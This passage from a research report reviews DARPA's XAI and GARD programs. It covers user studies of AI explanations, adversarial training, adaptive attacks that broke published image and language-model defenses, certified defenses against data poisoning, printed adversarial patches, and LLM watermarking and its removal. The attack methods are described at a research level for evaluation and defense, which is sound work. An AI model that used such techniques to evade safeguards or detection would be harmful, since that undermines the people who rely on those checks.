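| People with explained AI, against people alone | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with explained AI, against people with unexplained AI | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | Haag | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
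| People with explained AI but no feedback, against whichever did better alone | Berger and colleagues | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| People with explained AI and feedback, against whichever did better alone | Berger and colleagues | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Most of the benefit came from the AI's advice. With a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, adding an explanation raised accuracy by less than 2 points, and in the more careful studies the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Studies with a high risk of bias reported an effect of 0.28. Haag also found no significant differences between three kinds of explanation: those that show which inputs mattered, those that give similar examples, and those that describe what would have changed the output.

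Vaccaro and her co-authors also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered more. In one set of experiments they describe, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations would be least useful to people who are bad at the task, who need the most help.

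These averages don't establish whether explanations help people understand a system. Haag excluded 15 articles because their participants had to predict what a model would do, as Oregon State's participants did. A person could learn to predict an agent well without getting better at the agent's task.

Berger and his co-authors argue that most experiments gave explanations little chance to work. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants couldn't learn what a bad explanation looks like. In the reanalysis, people and explained AI together did better in studies with feedback than in studies without it, by 0.60. But only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came from studies with feedback, and no study had varied feedback on purpose, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other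 ways too.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models changed what people meant by an explanation. XAI's teams mostly tried to show how a system had reached its output. A chatbot usually gives reasons why its answer is correct. These reasons may have little to do with how it arrived at the answer, but users can still find them persuasive.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 308 American adults hard factual questions with correct and incorrect answers from a fictional assistant. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2 to 78.2 percent and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

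Links to sources worked better. When shown without an explanation, they raised agreement with correct answers to 73.4 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2 percent, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Explanations also helped when they were self-contradictory. In one example, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave population figures that put the share at about half. Participants accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, so users would have fewer of these clues to the remaining errors.

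The experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also supports giving users evidence they can check. Participants judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. When shown relevant passages from the document, they were faster than with the full text and about as accurate. When shown a language model's explanation, they were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

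Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. They got 37.0 percent right on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. In a second experiment with 100 people, neither written explanations nor heat maps significantly improved on the AI's answer alone. The heat maps came from covering parts of the puzzle, much as RISE does with photographs.

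On logic questions from the American law school admission test, by contrast, people did better with explanations. The AI was right on 60 percent of the questions. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5 percent, while those who also saw its written explanations scored 72.5 percent, better than the AI itself. They also corrected 47.5 percent of its errors, compared with 27.5 percent for the answers-only group. A reader can check a verbal argument line by line, which is harder to do with a description of a visual pattern. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

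A convincing but wrong answer can mislead doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

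Physicians were most likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong but its citations seemed to support it. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that no citation supported the AI. The physicians rated the citations themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. The study also had no group that saw the AI's answers without citations, so the overall gain in accuracy can't be attributed to showing sources.

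In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write explanations that led people to better decisions. Participants had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short text, and the explanations pointed out features to look for without giving a verdict. With ordinary explanations from leading models, 2,452 volunteers were right 51.3 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. They learned the correct answer after every text, but this feedback was not enough to make the explanations useful. However, they saw an average of only nine texts each, which gave them little time to learn.

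The researchers used the volunteers' 21,263 decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a given text and explanation. If *q* is the predicted chance that a person will decide correctly, the language model's reward for writing the explanation was

*reward* = max(1 + log *q*, −5)

before deductions for length and for straying too far from the original model. An explanation with a *q* of 0.7 earns about 0.64, and one with a *q* of 0.3 earns about −0.20, so the training favors explanations that work on people over ones that merely sound good. In a new experiment, these explanations led to an estimated accuracy of 63.7 percent, at least 8 percentage points better than explanations trained in other ways.

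The simulator is a narrow version of the computational model that DARPA had wanted from XAI's psychology team. It predicted 71.0 percent of individual decisions on new texts. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor could reach only 72.9 percent without information about the individual. But the simulator works for only one task and needed thousands of human decisions first. The training also rewards any hint that moves people toward the right answer, whether or not they learn to judge the next text for themselves.

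### User testing and its measures since XAI

Researchers continued to test explanations on people after XAI ended, and they now apply the same basic comparison to language models. The researchers who ran the experiments above work at Princeton, Microsoft, Bar-Ilan, Northwestern and the German Cancer Research Center, among other places. None of these institutions had led an XAI team. Most papers on explainability still don't address whether explanations help people.

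Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the previous decade. Only 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254, included a test of an explanation method on people.

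The true share is certainly higher, because the search left out "user study", the most common name for such an experiment, and missed experiments mentioned only in the body of a paper. Suh and her co-authors cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which only one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Many of the 128 papers tested students instead of the pilots, doctors or security experts the system was meant for, and some just asked participants whether an explanation was "explainable".

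XAI's psychology team had tried to improve on this kind of question by separating satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists himself, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller as the team's members. They kept publishing advice on measurement after the program ended, including a 2023 article in *AI Magazine* on the "minimum necessary rigor" for testing people and AI together.

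Later researchers make many of the same distinctions but often use other measures. Chanda's team used definitions of good reliance from Max Schemmer and others, and Cohen's team counted agreement with right answers and recovery from wrong ones. The Naval Research Laboratory's scoring system doesn't seem to have become a standard either. For a similar task in 2026, grading the designs of 33 user studies, Haag used Cochrane's Risk of Bias 2, a tool from medical research.

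The psychology team's warning about satisfaction still applies. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants strongly preferred a language model's explanation to highlighted words as a way of showing why a review might be fake. The effect was 1.27 standard deviations for satisfaction and 1.29 for understandability. Haag's estimate of the effect of explanations on accuracy was 0.09. These figures come from different comparisons, but a developer who measured only satisfaction could easily mistake a popular explanation for a useful one.

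### Short tasks and trained operators

XAI was meant for analysts and military operators, who might work with one system for months. Kim's participants spent a median of 15 minutes on the experiment, for $3.75, answering questions that the researchers had picked because most people would get them wrong. Operators know the subject, have had training on the system, and may be held responsible for mistakes. Their expertise could make explanations more useful, because they can spot bad reasons, or it could make explanations redundant. But expertise does not guarantee good judgment about AI. Vaccaro's team found no significant difference between types of participants, and Chanda's physicians still gave up correct answers.

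Errors are also unusually common in short experiments. The AI was wrong half the time in Kim's experiment and 40 percent of the time in two of Cohen's. If a system in the field is wrong once in 100 cases, a session of 30 cases would contain an average of 0.3 errors, too few to measure how people respond to them. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct outputs in a row may have stopped reading the explanations by the time one matters, and a short session can't show whether this happens.

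Feedback also differs. An intelligence analyst may not find out for months, if ever, whether a recommendation was right. A drone operator who sees the result of each decision within minutes is in a better position to learn. The studies without feedback that Berger's team criticizes could therefore be closer to the analyst's job than those in which participants are told the answer at once.

A more realistic experiment would follow trained operators for weeks, some with explanations and some without, and count the errors they missed. It would need many more cases than a typical laboratory study. Chanda's team recruited physicians from 21 countries and recorded 736 decisions, but the physician was right at first and the AI wrong in only 48 of them.

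## Robustness methods in later papers and attack tests

Robustness is easier to test than explanation because researchers don't have to recruit participants. They attack a model and count its wrong answers. But the count depends on the attacker's skill, so a model may look robust only because the attack was weak.

### The worst change within a limit

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Robust training does the same after an imagined attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

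min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *f_θ* is the model with parameters *θ*, *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the attacker's change, *ε* is the limit on its size, *L* is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part searches for the change that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts *θ* to reduce that loss. A common limit for images is 8/255 per pixel. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, this means a pixel with a value of 100 can range from 92 to 108, a change few people would notice.

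Adversarial training approximately solves the inner maximization problem, which is to find the change to a picture that raises the loss most within a set limit. It computes which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, pulls the result back inside the limit, and repeats. With ten such steps per picture, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

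An attack test may miss the worst change to an input, so a model's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its true robustness. A certified defense provides a lower bound, because it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. If a model keeps 60 percent accuracy under the best known attack and has a proof covering 40 percent of the test pictures, its worst-case accuracy is between 40 and 60 percent.

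Withstanding changes within the limit is a minimum requirement, because a model that fails against them will also fail against an attacker with more freedom.

### Adaptive attacks

Some defenses block standard attacks without removing the model's weakness. For example, a defense might round every pixel value before the model sees the picture. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so a standard attack has no direction to search in and fails. The pictures that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can adjust the search to account for it.

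In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defenses recently presented at leading machine-learning conferences and got around all of them. The developers had already tried adaptive attacks but still overestimated how robust the defenses were. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and his co-authors concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because a person has to study each defense and tune the attack to it.

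Certified defenses, which prove that a model's answer will stay the same for similar pictures, can still be fooled. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes the "Shadow Attack", which altered pictures beyond the certified limit but kept them looking natural. The defenses issued certificates for the wrong labels. The proofs were correct, because a wrong answer can also stay the same for similar pictures.

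The thirteen failures became public in February 2020, two months before Intel announced its GARD team, and they showed the risk of GARD's reliance on published attacks. DARPA promised to include attacks published during the program's four years, but none of these would be tuned to a newly invented defense. Google's self-study course on broken defenses partly made up for this.

According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), stricter testing greatly reduced the number of weak defenses that attracted attention. It also showed how hard it is to build a general defense. Adversarial training, which DARPA had hoped to improve on, performs poorly, but it was one of the few defenses to keep any advantage under adaptive attack.

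### A guarantee against poisoned data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a University of Maryland paper on data poisoning, came closer to the guarantee in GARD's name. Its acknowledgement lists HR001119S0026, the number of DARPA's call for GARD proposals, alongside the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Simons fellowship. GARD therefore almost certainly paid for part of the work, although the number identifies the call and not a particular award.

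The method splits the training data among many models and lets them vote:

1. Assign each training item to one of *k* groups, using a rule that depends only on the item itself. For pictures, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and used the remainder after dividing by *k*.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Show a new picture to all *k* models and choose the class with the most votes. In a tie, choose the class that comes first in a fixed list.

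If an attacker adds or removes one training item, only one group changes, so at most one model changes its vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. The number of added or removed items that the result is certain to survive is therefore

*ρ* = ⌊ ( *n_c* − max over *c′* ≠ *c* of [ *n_c′* + **1**(*c′* < *c*) ] ) / 2 ⌋

where *c* is the winning class, *n_c* is its number of votes, and *c′* is any other class. The term **1**(*c′* < *c*) is 1 if the rival comes earlier in the list, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The half-brackets mean rounding down.

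Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture of a road sign, 620 for "stop" and 380 for "speed limit", and "speed limit" comes first in the list. The formula gives (620 − 381) / 2 = 119.5, which rounds down to 119. After 119 switched votes, "stop" still wins by 501 to 499. One more switched vote produces a tie at 500, and "speed limit" wins because it comes first in the list. If "stop" came first, it would still win after 120 switched votes.

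Altering an existing picture counts as two changes because it amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one, possibly to a different group. A certificate of 119 therefore covers 119 added pictures or 59 altered ones.

The proof also requires each model to depend only on the contents of its group. Training normally involves random choices and depends on the order of the data, so one extra picture could affect everything after it. Levine and Feizi sorted each group before training and fixed the random choices in advance.

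The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The last column shows how many pictures can be added or removed while the vote stays provably correct for half the test pictures.

| Training set | Models | Average pictures per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
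| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Training more models on fewer pictures each works well for handwritten digits, because even a model that has seen only 20 of them learns something useful. On photographs, using more models makes the guarantee worse. With 1,000 models, the vote is right on fewer than half the test pictures, so there is no figure to report for the guarantee. The best guarantee for photographs covers nine changes among the 50,000 training pictures, or 0.018 percent, and the vote is wrong on about three test pictures in ten even without an attack.

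Training so many models takes less computing than one might expect, because each one trains quickly. Training 3,000 digit models one after another would take about thirteen and a half hours on a single graphics processor, and they can also train in parallel. But the system has to run every model each time it classifies a picture.

The guarantee improves if the attacker can change only the labels, because each model can then train on all the pictures while using only the labels in its own group. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models trained this way reached 89.0 percent accuracy. For half the test pictures, the guarantee held against 392 false labels, compared with 175 for the best earlier method. The method suits an organization that takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them.

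*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extended the voting scheme. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites the original scheme and another successor, Run-off Election, which Feizi co-wrote.

The voting scheme may have little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones in a training set of *N*. If a task takes 1,000 clean examples to learn and the training set has 50,000, the limit would be on the order of 50 poisoned examples. If the conjecture is true, the voting scheme is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided it uses the most efficient learner available. Better guarantees would then have to come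 mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

### Photographs of printed patches

A proof about training data does not protect a model against a printed pattern taped to a wall. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) studied how well such patterns work outside the laboratory. They worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that DARPA later listed among GARD's contributors, and DARPA released their dataset with the program's other tools. But the paper names no DARPA contract, and the dataset's photographs date from the summer of 2019, before most of GARD's research began.

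The team designed patches that make an object detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple, a person or a suitcase. They made 60 patches, one for each combination of ten target objects, two shapes and three detectors. Twenty volunteers photographed the printed patches, each ten inches across, with their phones in public places. They took 1,011 pictures from different distances and angles, indoors and outdoors, and a patch typically filled about 2 percent of the frame.

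The table shows how often a patch caused a false detection.

| Detector | Any false object, digital patch | Any false object, printed patch | Intended object, digital patch | Intended object, printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| SSD | 65% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 31% | 27% | 4% |

Printing and photographing the patches made them much less effective, but size probably explains some of the difference. The digital patches covered 5 to 25 percent of the picture, far more than most of the printed ones, and larger patches fooled the detectors more often. Printed patches made the detector report the intended object at most 17 percent of the time, even when they were designed for that detector. That rate is still serious for a self-driving car, because its camera would photograph the same patch many times as the car approached.

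Braunegg and his co-authors also trained a detector to find the patches. Its average precision was 0.94 out of 1 when it only had to locate a patch roughly, but a detector trained on squares and circles of random colored noise also scored 0.94. Both had probably learned to spot any bright, busy shape, and the team warned that an attacker could design patches with more natural colors and textures. Scores on the fixed set of 60 patches can't show whether a defense would work against such patches.

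*Segment and Complete* (2021), a paper by other researchers, used the photographs to test a defense that finds patches and removes them from a picture. It also added exact outlines of the patches to the dataset, which originally marked them only with boxes.

### GARD money in other subjects

Some papers that acknowledge GARD are not about attacks on models. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) lists GARD as its only sponsor, under an agreement titled "Provably Robust Deep Learning". CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss on a chosen share of examples, those the model handles worst. With 1,000 test examples and a share of 10 percent, it is the average loss on the worst 100. A developer might use it to make sure a medical model works as well for a small group of patients as for the majority.

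The mathematics resembles GARD's, since both replace an average with a worst case, but here nobody is trying to deceive the model. DARPA's call allowed for some of this work, because it also asked for systems that could withstand disturbances "encountered in real-world operation". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that robustness is also worth studying as a measure of progress in machine learning, separate from a model's ordinary performance.

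*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) moved further from GARD's subject. John Kirchenbauer, Tom Goldstein and others at Maryland wanted to help people recognize text from a language model. Such a model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, their method uses the previous one to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens and compute

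*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

where *g* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the length of the text, and *γ* is the green share of the vocabulary. A person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 green ones if half the vocabulary is green. A text with 140 has a *z* of 40/7.07, or about 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance.

With a threshold of 4 and a moderate preference for green tokens, the test detected 98.4 percent of watermarked texts of about 200 tokens and flagged no human-written texts. Changing a tenth of the words barely affected detection. Changing 30 percent made the watermark much harder to detect but tripled a standard measure of how unnatural the text was.

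Later work found more serious limits to watermarking. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that people can also forge a watermark to make human writing look machine-made. It cites a result that, under plausible assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark while keeping the text's quality. Research continued, with *HATS* (2025) dividing the vocabulary into three lists instead of two. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) still cites the Maryland method, and *WorldMark* (August 2026) cites the Maryland group's follow-up study of how reliable watermarks are.

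GARD's call defined deception as manipulating a model's inputs so that it makes mistakes. A watermark addresses a different problem, people mistaking a model's text for a person's, so by that definition the project fell outside the call's scope. The team still used the methods of robustness research, specifying what an attacker could do and testing the watermark against it. GARD was only one of nine funding sources in the acknowledgement, and the paper doesn't give its share.

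MIT's work on tracing predictions to training data is closer to GARD's aim, but its link to the program is uncertain. *Datamodels* (2022) and *TRAK* (2023) both cite DARPA contract HR001120C0015 but not the program it belonged to. The contract number suggests an award in fiscal 2020, when GARD was starting, but other DARPA programs also made awards that year.

A datamodel predicts what a model would answer if it had learned from a different selection of examples. The researchers train many models on random parts of the training set and fit a simple formula:

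output on *x* ≈ sum of the weights *θᵢ* of the training examples *i* that the model saw

A large positive weight *θᵢ* means example *i* pushes the model toward its answer. Researchers can check this by removing the examples with the largest weights, retraining the model and seeing whether its answer changes. TRAK estimates the weights with over 100 times less computation on average. In one comparison, it used 100 trained models to estimate how easily predictions would change, and did about as well as datamodels based on 50,000.

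The MIT researchers also tested TRAK on a language model. When they removed the training articles that TRAK identified as the source of certain facts, the model's accuracy on those facts fell by 34 percent. Surprisingly, it fell by only 12 percent when they removed the articles that stated the facts. The model may have learned the facts from articles that don't state them, either by combining several other facts or by picking up a pattern, such as learning from a sentence about Bulgarians that people from Korea are Koreans.

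Datamodels are directly relevant to data poisoning. Levine and Feizi prove that a prediction will stay the same under up to a certain number of changes to the training set, while datamodels can identify a small set of training examples whose removal changes a prediction. Datamodels are also an explainability method, since they show a user which examples led to an answer. *Datamodels* says that further evaluation, such as studies with people, would be needed to establish the method as a tool for interpreting predictions.

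### Robustness in 2026

Models can still be fooled by small changes to pictures. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported about 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255. The best undefended models classify about 99 percent of these pictures correctly without an attack, but almost none under this one. GARD's first measure was the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers, which here is roughly 74/99, or 0.75. That would pass the Phase 2 target of 0.7 but miss the Phase 3 target of 0.95. GARD's targets were also for larger and more varied pictures, which are harder to defend.

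Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still described robustness to small changes as largely unsolved when a revised version of their paper appeared at a leading conference in 2026. They argue that language models have made matters worse, because every part of the formal problem is harder to pin down:

- The loss *L* was simple for pictures, where an answer is either right or wrong. For a language model, researchers want to prevent "harmful" answers, which have no formal definition. They often ask another language model to judge, and a defense that filters text in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being secure.
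- The limit *ε* has no natural equivalent, since any text at all might produce a harmful answer. Some researchers also let the attacker modify the model itself.
- The search for the worst input works badly on text, so skilled people still find better attacks than automated methods do. Developers then train their models against known attacks and can't measure the worst case.

Rando and his co-authors also see little hope of giving certified defenses a formal foundation while the goals and limits are so vague. The voting scheme would be especially hard to apply because it needs many models, each trained on a small part of the data, and one training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

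Adaptive attacks have also broken defenses for language models. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others tested twelve recent defenses. Papers on most of them had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. The results were very similar to those of the 2020 study. Carlini also worked on that study and on Rando's paper, as did Florian Tramèr, so the pessimistic assessments come partly from the same people, though a successful attack is evidence regardless of what its inventor expected.

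Rando and colleagues also present arguments against their own view. Progress may seem slower because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, and companies protect them with several layers of safeguards, which have clearly helped users. Rando and colleagues accept much of this but distinguish the average case from the worst case. A safeguard that stops most attempts is valuable against casual misuse, but an attacker with time and money needs only one attempt to succeed. DARPA was concerned with this second kind of attacker.

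### What GARD could guarantee

GARD's researchers produced real guarantees, but these covered only a stated kind of attack up to a stated size, and for photographs that size was tiny. The "guaranteeing" in the program's name was therefore too strong if taken literally. DARPA had reason to expect this, because it had noted in its call for proposals that recent theory suggested attacks on deep networks might be inevitable.

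GARD's defenders can argue that limited guarantees and better testing were the most anyone could achieve. In late 2021, Draper described the goal as "to raise the bar on existing evaluation efforts", and compared GARD with cryptography, where systems improve because anyone may try to break them. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), written by outsiders, likewise describes GARD's output as a testbed, a toolbox and a benchmark dataset, and mentions no defense.

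The reply is convincing about what was possible, but testing was only the last of the call's three objectives, after a theoretical foundation and general defenses. Much of the improvement in testing also came from researchers who developed adaptive attacks, which GARD's rules did little to encourage.

The guarantees are limited but still useful, because a buyer can see from them exactly what a defense covers. An office that takes and stores its own training pictures might reasonably decide that nobody could secretly add more than nine. If it collected pictures from the internet instead, it would have to assume that an attacker could add thousands, so it would know that the certificate did not apply.

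## Where the teams and managers went

The stricter test counts a team as continuing if its core members still work together on the same subject under new funding. DARPA's slides of November 2017 list XAI's twelve teams and their senior members. GARD's teams are harder to identify. When DARPA released the program's tools in 2021, it named only the five organizations behind them. Most of the research teams appear only in award records, university announcements and funding acknowledgements, which indicate nine groups, though some may have shared a contract.

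The table's last column names a sponsor that began funding at least part of the team after its XAI or GARD work had started. A dash means this is unknown, and searching each researcher's grants might fill in several of these gaps.

| Program | Team | Lead or known members | Latest known joint work | Next known sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | UC Berkeley | Trevor Darrell | Kitware's toolkit only, 2026 | The CDAO, for Kitware |
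| XAI | Charles River Analytics | Brian Ruttenberg, Avi Pfeffer | 2021, on brittle agents | – |
| XAI | UCLA | Song-Chun Zhu | 2022, on robots that infer a user's values | Beijing Institute for General AI, for Zhu |
| XAI | Oregon State | Alan Fern | 2022, on after-action reviews | US Department of Agriculture |
| XAI | PARC | Mark Stefik | 2021, on explaining drones | – |
| XAI | Carnegie Mellon | Geoff Gordon, then Zico Kolter | 2021, on worst-case accuracy | DARPA, through GARD |
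| XAI | SRI International | Giedrius Burachas, Mohamed Amer | – | – |
| XAI | Raytheon BBN | William Ferguson | 2022, on facts in language models | National Science Foundation, for David Bau |
| XAI | UT Dallas | Vibhav Gogate | 2023, on mistakes in cooking videos | DARPA, through a program on task guidance |
| XAI | Texas A&M | Xia Hu | – | – |
| XAI | Rutgers | Patrick Shafto | 2022, on how people read saliency maps | – |
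| XAI | Psychology team | Robert Hoffman | 2023, on testing people and AI together | – |
| GARD | Maryland | Tom Goldstein | 2023, on watermarks | DARPA, through TIAMAT |
| GARD | Johns Hopkins and Maryland | Rama Chellappa, Soheil Feizi | 2021, on adversarial training | DARPA, for tracing attacks |
| GARD | Johns Hopkins | Raman Arora, Jeremias Sulam | 2020, on robustness theory | – |
| GARD | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Nati Srebro | 2020, on robustness theory | – |
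| GARD | University of Southern California | – | – | – |
| GARD | Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter, Pradeep Ravikumar | 2021, on worst-case accuracy | – |
| GARD | Intel and Georgia Tech | Jason Martin | 2024, on physical attacks | – |
| GARD | Wisconsin and Toronto | Somesh Jha, Nicolas Papernot | 2023, on collaborative learning | – |
| GARD | Testing tools (Two Six, IBM, MITRE, Chicago) | – | Separate tools since 2023 | The CDAO |

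Nine of the 21 teams, six from XAI and three from GARD, have a known later sponsor. That sponsor often funded only one partner or researcher from the team. There is no clear case of an XAI team keeping its whole core together to work on explanation with new funding.

A joint paper can appear long after the work it describes, so several of the XAI papers from 2022 may have been funded with the last of the program's money. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, by Intel researchers, credits GARD and came out in November 2024, six months after DARPA's agreements with some of the other teams had ended. Intel Labs also distributes the code that it and Georgia Tech submitted to GARD, but accepts no outside contributions to it.

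### Teams that found new sponsors

Kitware is the best example of a contractor that kept the same work. It was a junior partner in XAI, and DARPA's 2017 slides list only one of its researchers, Anthony Hoogs, on Berkeley's team. Brian Hu and Paul Tunison are listed first on its toolkit papers from both 2021 and 2023, and by 2023 the CDAO was paying for the work. Kitware depends on contracts and sells software for analyzing images, so it had a reason to look for another customer for the same product, whereas a Berkeley professor is more likely to win a grant by proposing something new.

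Two Six Technologies also kept working on Armory after it moved to the CDAO, but only three of the 35 people Ecosyste.ms lists as contributors to its code worked on it in the year to July 2025. The others may have taken with them much of what GARD's programmers had learned about testing defenses.

The UT Dallas team stayed together but changed subject. The 2017 slides list Gogate, Nicholas Ruozzi and Eric Ragan on a project to recognize what people were doing in cooking videos and let users correct the model. In 2023 all three co-authored CaptainCook4D, a collection of videos in which people follow recipes and sometimes make mistakes. The researchers now wanted a system that could detect a cook's errors, rather than one whose own errors users could spot. DARPA also paid for this work, through Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance, a program on AI assistants that talk people through physical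 tasks.

Kolter and Ravikumar of Carnegie Mellon moved from XAI to GARD. They were on the university's XAI team in 2017 and co-wrote *Boosted CVaR Classification*, a 2021 paper that credits only GARD. Their GARD agreement dates from fiscal 2020, so they had GARD funding before XAI ended.

Overlaps like this were common. PARC was an outside collaborator on a project about attacks on computer vision, according to UC Riverside's *ECE and CSE faculty receive new DARPA grant on adversarial machine learning* (2020), while it was still leading an XAI team. Feizi led a two-year DARPA project with three Johns Hopkins researchers to work out where an attack came from and how sophisticated it was, according to the University of Maryland's *Soheil Feizi Funded by DARPA to Develop Adversarial Counterattack Program*. His *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022)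 lists GARD as one of six funders. A researcher with several funders loses less when one program ends than that program's budget would suggest.

The psychology team is harder to classify because it passes the part of the test about working together, but its later funding is unknown. The 2017 slides list eight people from several institutions. Clancey later named four members, including himself, and his list of publications has four papers from 2022 and 2023. All four members co-wrote three of them. Over time their subject widened from explanation to testing "human–AI work systems", meaning people and AI doing a job together. Clancey names no sponsor for the later papers. Writing recommendations costs far less than running experiments, so four colleagues at three institutions could keep writing together for years without a new contract.

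### The end date, company pay and language models

Several of the best-known departures from XAI came much too early for the program's end to explain them. Gordon, who first led the Carnegie Mellon team, became research director of Microsoft's Montreal laboratory in early 2018, when XAI was less than a year old. His colleague Manuela Veloso left later that year to head AI research at the bank JPMorgan. Amer, one of SRI's two leads, co-founded the robotics company Robust.AI in 2019. Zhu left UCLA for Beijing in 2020, months before XAI ended, and founded an institute for general AI there.

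Other moves came too late to be explained by XAI's end. Anca Dragan, one of the Berkeley researchers on the 2017 slides, was leading a new AI safety and alignment organization at Google DeepMind by February 2024, almost three years after XAI had ended. Companies could offer her a salary, computing power and access to the largest models that a DARPA program of XAI's size could not have matched, even if it had run for another two years. Her new job was still close to XAI's broad concern with whether people can rely on AI, so her move was partly a change of employer, which a count of departures from universities would record as a loss.

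Even the count is difficult, because people like Kolter work in both industry and academia. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and took charge of its safety committee, and he co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI models. But he remained a professor at Carnegie Mellon and served on the doctoral committee for *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a University of Pennsylvania thesis.

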